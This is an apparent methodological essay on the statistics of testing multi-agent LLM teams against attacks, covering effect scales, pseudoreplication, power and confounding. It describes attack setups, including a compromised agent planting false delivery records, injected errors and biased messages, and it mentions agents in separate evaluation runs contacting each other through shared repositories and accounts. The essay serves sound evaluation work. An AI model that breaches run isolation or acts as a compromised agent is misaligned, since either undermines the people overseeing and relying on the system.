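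None of these scales is correct for every purpose. Absolute drops count extra failures, which are what the owner of a purchasing team pays for. But a system that succeeds only 5% of the time without an attack can't lose more than five points, and that doesn't make it robust. Relative drops avoid this problem, and they suit an attack that spoils a fixed fraction of the runs that would otherwise succeed. However, they depend on whether we count successes or failures. In the example, failures double in the first system (10% to 20%) and rise by only a fifth in the second (40% to 48%), so the ranking flips again. Odds ratios give the same ranking either way, but few people find them intuitive.

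In the invented experiment, the scales agree that the coordinated team is more robust. The equals lose 33% of their successes and the coordinated team loses 18%, with odds ratios of 0.17 and 0.41. When the scales disagree, a designer who chose one after seeing the data could get whichever answer they preferred. Choosing the scale in advance prevents this, and publishing all four rates lets readers calculate the results on the other scales.

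### More agents, same gap

*More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues, 2026) shows how much these choices matter. The study tested whether groups of agents handle damaged maths questions better than one agent does. Within a group, each agent was an independent call to the same model, and the agents voted on the answer without exchanging messages. The experiments covered six open models with roughly 4 to 14 billion parameters, four benchmarks and groups of up to 25 agents. Some questions contained stray punctuation at three levels of severity, and others contained spelling mistakes, including real ones from Wikipedia's edit history.

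Averaged over all models, benchmarks and question conditions, accuracy rose from 65.8% with one agent to 77.4% with 25. The next table compares clean questions with the Wikipedia typos, which lowered accuracy the most. Each row is an average over the models and benchmarks, and the figures for 25 agents come from averaging the paper's separate benchmark results.

| Agents | Clean | Typos | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Odds ratio |
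|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.8% | 60.6% | 8.2 points | 11.9% | 0.70 |
| 5 | 76.0% | 67.4% | 8.6 points | 11.3% | 0.65 |
| 10 | 78.9% | 70.2% | 8.7 points | 11.0% | 0.63 |
| 25 | 80.8% | 72.1% | 8.7 points | 10.8% | 0.61 |

More agents helped in both conditions, but the gap between them hardly moved. In points it grew slightly, as a share of successes it shrank slightly, and in odds it got clearly worse. The title's claim that the gap "persists" is a fair description of the absolute drop, and somebody who wanted to argue that voting improves or harms robustness could find a scale for either. (The paper's summary table appears to show the gap shrinking to 7.0 points at 20 agents. Three of the entries for Gemma 3 4B in that row duplicate figures for Qwen models, and with the typo figure from the benchmark results the gap is 8.6.)

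The results for punctuation noise show the difference between attacked scores and losses. The average loss from the heaviest punctuation grew from 3.6 points with one agent to 4.2 with ten and 4.4 with 25. Alavi and colleagues' conclusion that five to ten agents largely neutralise the noise is therefore easier to defend as a claim about attacked scores. Five agents reading heavily punctuated questions scored 71.8%, while one agent reading clean questions scored 68.8%. Adding agents can make up for the noise, but the larger group would score higher on clean questions.

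The average loss of eight or nine points also depends on the choice of tasks, because it gives four very different benchmarks equal weight. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, typos lowered scores by about 19 points with either one agent or 25. On MultiArith, which has simpler arithmetic problems, typos had almost no effect with either number of agents.

Alavi and colleagues suggest that the gap persists because the typos lead every copy of the model to the same wrong answer. Voting corrects mistakes that agents make independently, so it can't correct one that they all share. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how strongly the agents' errors were correlated. The study also has no messages between agents and no adaptive attacker, so it is poor evidence about what a compromised worker could do to the supplier team.

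### Total and direct effects

A coordinator changes the route that messages take, and it may also change how many messages the team sends, how much each agent remembers and how much computation a run uses. The total effect of the coordinator includes all of these consequences. The 15 points in the invented experiment are a total effect, which is what a builder needs to know when deciding whether to install a coordinator. Zhang likewise argues that the extra computation used by an add-on tool for agents is part of the treatment, not a confounder.

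A researcher might instead want to know whether the routing helps when the number of messages stays the same. This is a direct effect, the effect of a treatment when something it would normally change is held fixed. The designer could have both teams send exactly 40 messages, with a rule for dividing them among the agents, or give both teams the same read-only notes file. A shared maximum would be a weaker control, because one team might use far less than the other. Zhang discusses a study of web-browsing agents by Hajimiri and colleagues, in which the gains from added components often vanished once the plain agent could take 15 steps instead of 10 and received trimmed page descriptions. That comparison matched the agents' budgets only approximately, but it suggests that some of the gain came from doing more work.

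The designer can also fix what the messages contain. Chataigner and colleagues replaced the chosen agent's answer with prepared text, so they controlled what entered each network. If the experimenter instead tells an agent to lie, the model chooses the wording, and a worker might lie more carefully to a coordinator than to its peers. That difference is part of the total effect, but prepared text removes it.

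Analysts sometimes try to estimate a direct effect with less work by running the ordinary experiment and then comparing only the runs that look alike. Suppose each arrangement has 100 attacked runs, and the analyst keeps those in which the false delivery record reached the agent drafting the recommendation. In the team of equals, the record always gets through, and 60 of the 100 runs succeed. In the coordinated team, the coordinator blocks the record in 40 runs, of which 36 succeed, and passes it on in 60, of which 34 succeed. The coordinated team succeeds in 70 runs overall, but its success rate in the 60 runs the analyst keeps is 57%, so the coordinator looks slightly harmful next to the 60% rate among equals.

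This comparison discards the runs in which the coordinator caught the false record. It also isn't a fair test of the coordinator's other effects, because the records that fooled the coordinator were probably the most convincing ones, while the equals' 100 runs include the clumsy ones too. To measure the coordinator's effect once a false record has got through, the experimenter should deliver the same record to the drafter in both arms.

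Random assignment doesn't prevent this bias, because the analyst selects runs by something that happened after assignment. Zhang gives an extreme example in which agents succeed half the time whether or not they have a tool, so the tool has no effect. By coincidence, agents with the tool consult it in exactly the runs that will succeed. An analyst who keeps only the tasks on which the agent consulted the tool will find a 100% success rate with the tool. Separate runs without it on the same tasks will succeed 50% of the time, so the tool appears to add 50 percentage points.

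Attack success rates can have a similar problem. Alavi and colleagues describe theirs as the share of questions answered correctly without noise that the group gets wrong with noise. A larger group answers more questions correctly without noise, so its rate covers a different and probably harder set. Suppose one agent solves 60 easy problems, then gets six of them wrong when typos are added, a rate of 10%. A group of 25 agents solves the same 60 plus 20 hard ones, then gets three easy problems and seven hard ones wrong with typos. Its rate of 12.5% looks worse, although it got half as many of the shared problems wrong.

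Such rates also include randomness. If an agent has an even chance of solving a problem, half of its correct answers will become wrong on a second attempt, even without an attack. Counting changed answers can still reveal harm that doesn't show up in averages. In one arrangement that Chataigner and colleagues tested, biased text changed up to 20% of the final decisions by the model Gemma-4-12B, but their main fairness measure barely moved because many of the changes cancelled out. They compared such counts with the number of changes between pairs of runs without biased text to estimate how many were due to chance.

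If a defence intervenes during a run, the experimenter must also decide what happens afterwards. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) gives the example of reviewing an agent's proposed tool call, which may change how many calls the agent goes on to make. The paper distinguishes the effect of one review when later reviews occur at random from its effect when there are no later reviews, and separates both from the gain produced by a whole policy of reviewing. If the supplier team's coordinator can challenge a suspicious message, the estimand should state whether it can challenge later ones too.

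### One model or models in general

The invented experiment uses a single model, and its 15-point result could be quite different with another. In the study by Kavathekar and colleagues, which arrangement was safer depended on the model. With GPT-4o, a central orchestrator scored 36.5 for safety and agents taking turns scored 25.3. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the orchestrator scored 32.2 and agents taking turns scored 37.5. Across the ten models tested in both arrangements, the orchestrator was safer with eight, by up to 18 points, and less safe with both Gemini models, by up to 19. Its average advantage was 5.5 points. These are scores under attack rather than losses from a clean baseline, but a loss could vary between models in the same way.

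The orchestrator was safer with GPT-4o and safer on average across these ten models, but it was not safer with every model. To claim that orchestrators are usually safer, one would need to argue that these ten resemble the models people will use, which is partly a statistical problem. The average is also a poor guide for a builder who has already chosen Gemini.

Which type of attack does more damage can also depend on the model. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* compared rewriting an agent's profile to make it faulty with inserting errors into agents' messages. Inserted errors did more damage with GPT-3.5, while rewritten profiles did more with GPT-4o. *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gave newer models the same corrupted information and found that teams on GPT-5-mini took a detour and then recovered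 in 48.6% of cases, compared with 38.3% for Qwen3-235B and 35.4% for Llama 3.1 70B. A coordinator might add much less to a team whose model already recovers often.

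## What counts as one observation, and how many are needed

The calculations for the supplier team treated its four success rates as exact. In a real experiment they would be estimates, and their precision would depend on the number of independent observations. Ten runs of a five-agent team produce ten recommendations, fifty sets of agent notes and perhaps thousands of messages. An experimenter who counts each message as an independent observation will report results that look far more precise than they are.

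### One run, one observation

Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, describes a researcher who simulates a million data packets in a single run of a network and claims a million observations. All the packets share one network layout and one random seed, so the researcher has observed only one network. If those conditions are unusually good, every packet benefits, and a second million from the same run would benefit too.

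Pseudoreplication is the mistake of counting dependent observations as if they were independent. The term goes back to a 1984 paper by Stuart Hurlbert on field experiments in ecology. To avoid this mistake, Krishnamachari recommends finding the level at which the experimenter sets up conditions afresh, reducing the data from each setup to one number, and comparing those numbers.

For the supplier team, one observation is one run. Each run starts with an empty notes file, but within a run the agents read what the others write. If a compromised worker slips a false delivery record into the notes early on, the drafter may repeat it and the reviewer may approve it. That would count as one successful attack, even though the same false record appears in the work of three agents. Each run therefore gives one result, which is whether the team recommended an acceptable supplier. By this standard,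 the 237 violations in the mixed town of *Emergence World* all belong to a single observation.

Conversation between agents also complicates causal comparisons. Holland's notation gives each unit two possible results, one per treatment, and this works only if a unit's result doesn't depend on how the experimenter treats other units. Statisticians call such dependence interference. Suppose an experimenter compromises one randomly chosen agent in each supplier team and uses its four colleagues as the control group. The compromised agents write false notes in 80% of runs and their colleagues in 30%, so the effect of being compromised appears to be 50 percentage points. But in teams with no compromised agent, agents write false notes in only 5% of runs. The attack therefore raised the rate by 75 points for the compromised agents and by 25 for their colleagues. The comparison within teams understated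 the first effect and missed the second.

With five agents that may each be compromised or not, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns, and an agent's behaviour could differ under every one. Methods for estimating effects in such settings include those of Hudgens and Halloran (2008) and Aronow and Samii (2017). An experimenter who only wants to compare two arrangements can avoid most of the difficulty by treating the whole run as the unit. Each run then has two possible results, one under each arrangement, provided that nothing passes from one run to another.

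### An experiment with identical agents

Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, tested how conversation affects agents that start out the same. Their test, SocCogEval, uses eight copies of one model with identical prompts and settings. The copies differ at most in a private brief, a short document about a budget decision. In the Greenfield scenario, the agents divide a $10 million community grant among five areas. In the Riverton scenario, they divide $5 million between technology and support for workers at a manufacturing firm.

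In the main condition, four agents receive one brief and four receive another with different priorities. In each of 30 rounds, the agents pair off within their own group for short conversations. Before and after the 30 rounds, every agent fills in the BFI-10, a ten-question personality test unrelated to budgets. Zheng and colleagues combine the answers into scores for five traits and calculate drift by adding up how far each score moved, ignoring direction. An agent whose extraversion rises by 1 and whose openness falls by 0.5, with no other changes, has a drift of 1.5.

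| Condition | Runs per scenario | Average drift, Greenfield | Average drift, Riverton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefs and conversation | 8 | 1.680 | 1.625 |
| Briefs and solo writing | 5 | 1.450 | 1.425 |
| Briefs only | 5 | 0.763 | 0.713 |
| Conversation only | 5 | 2.413 | 1.363 |
| Neither | 3 | 1.188 | 0.979 |

In seven further runs per scenario, all eight agents had the same brief and could talk to any other agent. These runs served only as a reference because they changed both the briefs and the topology.

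The main comparison holds the briefs fixed and switches conversation on or off. Conversation raised drift by 0.917 in Greenfield and 0.912 in Riverton, or about 0.18 points per trait on a five-point scale. Each of the eight Greenfield runs with conversation drifted more than any of the five without it. If conversation had no effect, a separation this complete would occur by chance once in 1,287 times (p = 0.0008). The corresponding probability in Riverton was 0.0039. Agents that never talked also drifted, because the software drew their answers at random. When the researchers repeated the test at temperature zero, the agents with briefs alone didn't change, and the effect of conversation grew to 1.227 in Greenfield and 1.094 in Riverton.

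In the solo control, each agent reasoned about the budget without a partner, using the same number of model calls as in the conversations. Solo writing raised drift by 0.688 and 0.713, which is 75% and 78% of the effect of conversation. The remaining 0.230 and 0.200 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14 and 0.39). Much of the shift therefore seems to come from generating a lot of text about the budget, whether or not anyone else takes part. The solo runs also took place later and on a different server configuration, which could have widened or narrowed the remaining gap.

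Zheng and colleagues did not preregister the personality test as their main outcome, so they had not publicly committed to it before the experiment. They also measured how readily agents gave in to a majority and how consistently agents worded their positions, and conversation changed both in Riverton but neither in Greenfield. If the personality test had given this mixed result, they might have chosen a different main outcome. This is less worrying because the test showed similar effects in two unrelated scenarios, and the researchers did fix the design of the solo control before looking at its results. The size of the effect also varies widely between models. In smaller experiments with three runs per condition, it averaged 0.09 for GPT-4.1-mini and 3.13 for Qwen3-VL-32B.

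The title claims more than that conversation changes agents. It claims that conversation makes them dependent, and an average shift doesn't show this. Eight agents could all drift further after talking and still be no more like each other than like agents in other runs. The direct measure of dependence is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between runs. It is zero if agents in the same run are no more alike than agents in different runs, and one if agents in the same run are identical. (Estimates can fall slightly below zero by chance.)

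For drift, the intraclass correlation among agents with briefs and conversation was −0.079 in Greenfield and 0.034 in Riverton. Among agents with briefs alone, it was 0.129 in Greenfield and 0.043 in Riverton. The highest value came from agents that never talked to each other. With only five or eight runs, an estimate can easily be off by 0.1, so none of the four values is good evidence of dependence among agents.

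Dependence did appear on the topic the agents discussed. Zheng and colleagues measured in Greenfield how much more agents' wording overlapped within a group than between groups. This gap grew from 0.059 to 0.087 over the conversations but stayed flat during solo writing. Part of the convergence may be shared vocabulary, but the supplier team's agents also discuss their recommendation, so it is probably closer to this case than to a personality test. Counting agents separately would be safe only after establishing that the correlation is close to zero, which would take many runs.

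### What dependence costs

The cost of dependence follows from the variance of an average. Suppose each of m agents in a run has a score with variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their total is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ²:

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²

Dividing by m² gives the variance of the average:

(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the agents were independent, the variance would be σ²/m. The term in square brackets, called the design effect, is the factor by which dependence inflates the variance. With eight agents and the highest correlation that Zheng and colleagues found, it is 1 + 7 × 0.129 ≈ 1.9. The 40 agents in those five runs therefore provide about as much information as 21 independent ones, and treating all 40 as independent makes the reported standard error (the typical error of an estimate) 28% too small.

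Each agent added to a run contributes less information than the one before. Dividing m, the number of agents in the run, by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent agents, which cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between agents in the same run. At a correlation of 0.129, the limit is about eight, even for a run with a thousand agents. If the agents in each run all adopt the same answer, ρ is one and each run is equivalent to a single agent.

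The same data can provide very strong or inconclusive evidence, depending on whether each agent or each run counts as one observation. Zheng and colleagues repeated part of their experiment without the software that summarises conversations into memory, using three runs with briefs and conversation and three with neither. In Greenfield, a conventional test that treated the 48 agents as independent gave p = 0.00000006. Treating the six runs as the units gave p = 0.10, the lowest value possible in a two-sided permutation test comparing three runs with three. Zheng and colleagues rightly describe this result as exploratory, but their formal rule for declaring a positive result still relies partly on agent-level tests. One of the rule's criteria compares having both briefs and conversation with having neither, and in Riverton that comparison gives p = 0.002 across agents and 0.0545 across runs.

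### Keeping runs apart

Using the run as the unit assumes that runs are independent, which they may not be. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that agents in supposedly separate evaluation runs have found each other through public code repositories and shared accounts. A leftover notes file could also link runs, for example by carrying a warning about the compromised worker from run 12 into run 13.

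An experimenter can prevent most such contact by giving every run its own container, accounts, passwords and empty memory, and destroying them all when the run ends. The account with the model provider may also need checking, since some services carry over information from earlier conversations. If the task requires the web, a recorded copy of the relevant pages is safer than live access, because agents can post messages on live sites as well as read them. Simultaneous runs can also slow each other down, and a coordinated team that sends more messages may have more timeouts on a busy server. Limiting the number of simultaneous runs reduces this problem.

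To check that runs are isolated, the experimenter can plant a different random word in each run's files and search every other run's logs for it. If the word from run 12 turns up in run 13's logs, the two runs are no longer separate observations. The safest response is to fix the leak and rerun both, and the next best is to count them as one observation.

### More scenarios or more repeats

Even isolated runs tend to have similar results if they use the same scenario. For the supplier team, a scenario is a purchasing request with its documents and its false delivery record. Some false records are much easier to spot than others. Five runs of an easy scenario will mostly succeed, so they provide less information about scenarios in general than one run of each of five different scenarios.

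Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy*, use a standard formula to separate the two sources of uncertainty. If an experimenter runs N scenarios R times each, the variance of the average success rate is

Var = (σ_b² + μ_w/R) / N

Here σ_b² is the variance in true success probability between scenarios, and μ_w is the average variance within a scenario, which comes from the randomness of individual runs. A scenario with success probability p has a within-scenario variance of p(1 − p), which is 0 if it always succeeds and reaches its maximum of 0.25 if it succeeds half the time.

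Suppose σ_b² is 0.05 and μ_w is 0.16. For outcomes that are either success or failure, the two always add up to the overall success rate times the failure rate. Their total of 0.21 is 0.7 × 0.3, which fits the coordinated team's 70% success rate under attack. An experimenter who can afford 100 runs could spend them in two ways:

- 20 scenarios with five repeats: √[(0.05 + 0.16/5) / 20] = 0.064
- 100 scenarios with one run each: √[(0.05 + 0.16) / 100] = 0.046

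These standard errors correspond to 95% margins of error of about 13 and 9 percentage points. Repeats reduce only the second term in the formula, so even unlimited repeats of the 20 scenarios would leave a standard error of 0.050, which is larger than the standard error from 100 single runs.

How much this matters depends on the actual variances. The table compares measurements from three studies that ran the same tasks repeatedly. None tested teams, so the numbers are only a rough guide to what a multi-agent experiment would find.

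| Study | What the researchers repeated | Between tasks (σ_b²) | Within tasks (μ_w) | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Each of 99 coding problems, 5 times | 0.08–0.22 | 0.01–0.09 | 0.59–0.95 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues, GAIA | Each of 165 tool-use questions, 64 times | 0.02–0.19 | 0.04–0.09 | 0.30–0.77 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues, FRAMES | Each of 50 research questions, 64 times | 0.09–0.17 | 0.06–0.10 | 0.50–0.74 |
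| Bjarnason and colleagues | A whole benchmark of 500 coding tasks, 10 times | not given | 0.02–0.16 | not given |

The intraclass correlation here is between repeated runs of one task, not between agents in one run, and equals σ_b² / (σ_b² + μ_w). The invented values give 0.24, which is lower than any in the table, so they describe a team whose results are unusually erratic. With the variances that Zhou and colleagues measured for GPT-4.1 (0.188 between problems and 0.055 within them), using 100 scenarios instead of 20 would reduce the standard error from 0.100 to 0.049.

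In that study, a model either passed all five attempts at a problem or failed all five about 80% of the time, so even an infinite number of repeats would have narrowed the typical model's confidence interval by only 14%. The study used a fairly low temperature of 0.3, and a higher one would probably make repeats more useful.

Zhou and colleagues also show that pooling all 495 results for a model as if they were independent gives an interval of the wrong width. The interval is about half as wide as it should be for a conclusion about new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for a conclusion about the 99 tested problems alone, because the difficulty of a fixed set of problems adds no random variation. With correct intervals for new problems, the data could not separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard.

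The GAIA and FRAMES figures come from *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025), though some of the within-task variances were calculated from the paper's correlations. Behaviour was most erratic on GAIA's hardest questions, where GPT-4o with web search had an intraclass correlation of 0.30 and GPT-5 had 0.63. One formula in the paper divides by the total number of trials, which is pseudoreplication. For GPT-5 on the easiest questions, that formula would give a margin of ±1.6 points, while the paper's results table gives ±9.4.

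In the fourth row, Bjarnason and colleagues use "run" to mean one pass over all 500 tasks. The standard deviation between passes was between 0.7 and 1.8 percentage points, with a median of 1.5. Since the tasks stay the same, the variance of a pass is roughly μ_w/500, which gives the range in the table. They calculate that detecting a two-point improvement at the median standard deviation takes nine runs per agent. That is 4,500 attempts at individual tasks, so it isn't comparable to nine runs of a supplier team.

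Repeats do have their uses. A new scenario may take someone hours to write, while another run costs only computation. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of repeats as

R* = √(μ_w × c_p / (σ_b² × c_g))

where c_p is the cost of a new problem and c_g the cost of a run. With the invented variances, if writing a scenario costs as much as ten runs, R* is about 5.7, so five or six repeats are best. If scenarios are free, one run each is best. Repeating at least some scenarios is also the only way to measure the two variances separately.

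A company that buys only 20 kinds of equipment might care only about those 20 scenarios. The variance is then μ_w/(NR), so any plan that divides 100 runs equally among the scenarios, including five runs of each, gives a standard error of 0.040. The experimenter has to decide which claim to make before choosing the formula.

### How many runs the comparison needs

The supplier experiment tests two arrangements, equals and coordinator, each with and without the attack, which makes four cells. The quantity of interest is the 15-point difference between the two losses. Power is the probability that an experiment detects a real difference of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80% power at the 5% level, which means an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if there is a real difference of that size and a 5% chance if there is no difference.

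A single run that succeeds with probability p has variance p(1 − p). The uncertainty of all four rates feeds into the difference between losses, so their variances add up:

0.90 × 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.85 × 0.15 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.6675

With n runs in each cell, the standard error of the result is √(0.6675/n). To have 80% power, the true difference must be 2.8 standard errors. Of these, 1.96 bring the result to the threshold of significance, and another 0.84 ensure that 80% of experiments clear it. Solving for n gives

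n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.6675 / 0.15² ≈ 233

The experiment therefore needs about 233 runs per cell, or 932 in total. Smaller experiments can detect only larger differences:

| Runs per cell | Total runs | Difference they can detect with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 72 points |
| 30 | 120 | 42 points |
| 100 | 400 | 23 points |
| 233 | 932 | 15 points |
| 524 | 2,096 | 10 points |

A difference of 72 points is hardly possible, because if the coordinated team loses 15 points, the equals would have to fall from 90% to 3%. (Success rates near zero vary less, so the real figure is closer to 64 points, and the formula is only approximate with ten runs.) An experiment with ten runs per cell would detect the true 15-point difference only about 9% of the time. An estimate would have to be at least 51 points to be significant, so any significant estimate would exaggerate the benefit more than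 threefold. If researchers published only their significant results, the published estimates would be similarly exaggerated.

Krishnamachari suggests at least ten random seeds for a typical computing experiment and calls 30 comfortable. That advice works better for measurements such as network delay, where each run gives a precise number. A run of the supplier team gives only a success or a failure, so 30 runs per cell is far too few to detect most differences a builder would care about.

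Measuring robustness also takes more runs than comparing performance under attack. With the same variances, detecting a 15-point gap between the two attacked rates would take only 157 runs per arm, or 314 in total, about a third of the 932 needed for the difference of losses. A researcher who can't do that many runs might compare performance under attack instead, as long as the paper's title makes that clear.

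The figure of 233 runs per cell holds if every run uses a new scenario. If each scenario were run five times, with different scenarios in each cell, an intraclass correlation of 0.24 would give a design effect of 1.95 and raise the requirement to about 455 runs per cell. Using the same scenarios in all four cells avoids much of this increase, because a hard scenario then lowers all four rates. Continuing every arm from the same saved state (a paired start) may reduce the requirement further.

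### What zero failures can show

Small experiments often end with no failures at all. Suppose the coordinated team withstands an attack in all ten runs. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of ten successes in a row would be 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the result is quite compatible with one failure in ten. The upper 95% bound is the highest failure rate that would still produce ten successes at least 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)¹⁰ equal to 0.05 gives

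p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

Ten perfect runs therefore cannot rule out a failure rate of one in four. When the number of runs, n, is larger, the upper bound on the failure rate is close to 3/n, so zero failures in 100 runs rule out rates above about 3%. It takes 59 runs without a failure to rule out rates above 5%, and 299 to rule out rates above 1%.

These bounds assume independent runs. If the 100 runs were five repeats of 20 scenarios, and each scenario either always fails or never does, the experimenter has seen only 20 independent successes, and the bound is 14%. Eight agents that all behave well in a single run count as one observation, so the failure rate could still be as high as 95%. The bound also applies only to the attack tested, and a more skilful attacker could succeed far more often.

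A perfect record in one arm is also weaker evidence for a difference than it looks. For example, the coordinated team might fail in none of ten runs while the equals fail in three of ten. If the arrangement made no difference, the three failures would all fall in the same arm about 21% of the time.

### Pilots and stopping rules

The number of runs needed depends on variances that the researcher can estimate with a pilot, a small trial run of the whole procedure. Krishnamachari recommends a pilot of about ten seeds for experiments that test both treatments on the same seeds. The researcher uses the pilot to calculate s, the standard deviation of the difference between treatments, and separately chooses Δ, the smallest difference that matters. About 8/(Δ/s)² seeds then give 80% power at the 5% level. (A chart caption in Krishnamachari's guide gives nearly 80 seeds as enough when Δ is 0.2 standard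 deviations, but the formula gives 200.) An estimate of s from ten seeds can easily be off by a quarter, which changes the required number by about half, so it is wise to add a margin.

The pilot has to run some scenarios more than once to estimate how much of the variance lies between scenarios. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs per problem were enough for a rough estimate, with a typical error of about 0.1 in the intraclass correlation. The average of so few runs is noisy, which makes scenarios seem to differ more than they do, so the analyst must subtract μ_w/R from the variance of the scenario averages, as Zhou and colleagues do. Mustahsan and colleagues did not make this correction, and their estimate of the intraclass correlation for GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions fell from 0.43 with two trials to 0.30 with 64. The uncorrected noise is enough to explain most of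 this fall, which they attribute to regression to the mean.

A pilot is much less useful for estimating the size of the effect. With ten runs per cell, the standard error of the difference between losses is 26 points, so a true difference of 15 could easily show up as 30. A designer who relied on the estimate of 30 would plan 59 runs per cell, and the main experiment would have only a 29% chance of detecting the true difference. It is better to plan for the smallest difference that would change the builder's decision. The pilot will also reveal faults in the procedure, such as a false record that never reaches the other agents. Because the designer will change the procedure to fix these, the pilot runs shouldn't count towards the final result.

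The plan should also specify when to stop collecting runs. Suppose the experimenter checks the results after every 50 runs per cell and stops at the first significant difference. Each check is another chance for a false positive, so the probability of finding a significant difference when there is none rises from 5% with one check to about 14% with five and about 19% with ten.

The simplest rule is to fix the number of runs and test once at the end. An experimenter who wants to be able to stop early can schedule a few checks and require stronger evidence at each. Five checks at the 1% level keep the total false-alarm rate at or below 5%, but they reduce power, so the maximum number of runs has to be somewhat larger. Stopping because the money has run out does not bias the comparison, provided the results don't influence the decision.

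People who test for security often stop as soon as an attack works, which inflates the average success rate they report. Suppose an attack succeeds in 5% of runs, and each tester stops at the first success and reports one success out of the total number of runs. About a third will need more than 20 runs and report a rate below 5%. About half will succeed within 14 runs and report at least 7%, and one in ten will succeed on the first or second run and report 100% or 50%. Their reported rates would average about 16%, three times the true rate. To measure how often an attack works, testers need to choose the number of runs in advance and complete them all.

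## Making agent pools comparable

An agent pool is the set of agents in a run, described by their number, models, roles and permissions. Two arrangements can appear to differ in robustness just because their pools differ, and adding runs won't fix this.

### Unequal shares of models

Suppose an archive holds 100 attacked runs of topology A and 100 of topology B. All agents in a run use the same model, either X or Y. Model X is more common under A and model Y under B. The attack succeeds in 10% of runs on X and 50% of runs on Y, regardless of topology.

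| Topology | Attacks succeeding on X | Attacks succeeding on Y | Pooled rate | Standardised rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 18% | 30% |
| B | 2 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 42% | 30% |

The pooled rates make B look more than twice as vulnerable, although topology has no effect. Standardisation corrects this by calculating the rate for each model separately and then averaging with the same weights for both topologies. With equal weights, both topologies come to (10 + 50)/2 = 30%. A builder who plans to use X for 90% of jobs could weight the rates accordingly and get 14% for both. If B helped on one model and hurt on the other, which topology looked better would depend on the weights, so a paper should also give the rate for each model.

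Reweighting makes the comparison somewhat less precise, because A's rate on Y comes from only 20 runs. The standard error of the difference between the standardised rates is 7.3 percentage points, compared with 5.8 if each topology had 50 runs on each model. The unbalanced archive would need about 56% more runs to reach the lower standard error.

Reweighting is enough if every model appears under both topologies and runs on the same model don't differ in other ways that matter. It fails when a combination is missing. If A had run only on X and B only on Y, the archived rates would be 10% and 50%, and either the model or the topology could explain the whole gap. Reweighting couldn't separate the two effects, because there would be no runs of A on Y or B on X to weight. If only B on Y is missing, the analyst can still compare the topologies on X. Extending the result to Y requires assuming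 that topology has the same effect on both models, which is risky given that the safer arrangement in *TAMAS* changed between GPT-4o and Gemini.

Tasks can be tied to topologies in the same way. Mazumder, Dipta and colleagues (2026) built 900 tasks for teams of agents in *AGENTCOLLABBENCH*, each designed for one topology. For example, a code review passes from agent to agent in a chain, while a task that requires consensus connects all the agents. They compared topologies on sets of tasks balanced by field and difficulty, and found that topology explained 7% to 40% of the variance in how far a planted identifier travelled through the team.

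Mazumder and colleagues argue that moving a task to a topology it wasn't designed for would create a mismatch that nobody would build in practice. This is a good reason to keep each task in one topology if the aim is to describe teams as people build them. But because no task appears under two topologies, the balancing can't remove differences between tasks that the field and difficulty labels miss. A builder who wants to know what would happen if they rewired an existing team needs results for the same task under both topologies, including the effects of any mismatch.

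### When structure comes with everything else

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* reports that a faulty agent lowered performance by 5.5 points in hierarchical teams, 10.5 in flat teams and 23.7 in linear teams, where work passes one way down a chain. These teams differed in more than structure, because each structure was represented by two existing frameworks with their own prompts, roles and numbers of agents. The table shows the results for writing code with GPT-3.5 when the researchers inserted errors into one agent's messages.

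| Framework | Structure | Agents | Faulty agent | Score without errors | Score with errors | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Linear | 5 | Code engineer | 50.0 | 26.8 | 23.2 |
| Self-collaboration | Linear | 3 | Coder | 76.2 | 40.9 | 35.3 |
| Camel | Flat | 2 | Assistant | 62.2 | 29.3 | 32.9 |
| SPP | Flat | 2–5 | Programmer | 65.2 | 34.8 | 30.4 |
| MAD | Hierarchical | 3 | Debater | 62.2 | 53.7 | 8.5 |
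| AgentVerse | Hierarchical | 4 | Solver | 72.6 | 49.4 | 23.2 |

The hierarchical AgentVerse lost the same number of points as the linear MetaGPT. Most of the advantage of hierarchy on this task comes from MAD, in which two debaters answer the same question and a judge decides. When one debater is faulty, an honest agent has still answered the question. The paper attributes the resilience of hierarchies to a higher-level agent that sees several answers to the same subtask. This explanation relies on redundancy as much as hierarchy, so a flat team with two coders might benefit too.

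The faulty agent's share of the team also varied, from a fifth in MetaGPT to half in Camel. Self-collaboration and SPP attempted only the coding task, so on the other three tasks MetaGPT was the only linear system and Camel the only flat one. The ranking was the same with Llama 3.1 70B, with losses of 9.2, 37.8 and 61.9 points when the researchers rewrote an agent's profile to make it faulty. This shows that the ranking isn't peculiar to GPT models, but it can't separate the effect of structure from the effects of other differences between the frameworks.

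An appendix describes a much better matched test, with four agents in both arms. In one arm a leader coordinated three workers, and in the other all four exchanged answers with each other. On maths problems, the score of the team with a leader fell from 36 to 30 with a rewritten profile and to 28 with inserted errors. The score of the team without one fell from 28 to 20 and 16. The leader therefore reduced the loss by two points in the first case and four in the second, which is only one and two questions on the 50-question maths set. The direction supports the paper's conclusion, but the evidence is far weaker than the gap between 5.5 and 23.7 suggests.

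### Team size, attackers and their share

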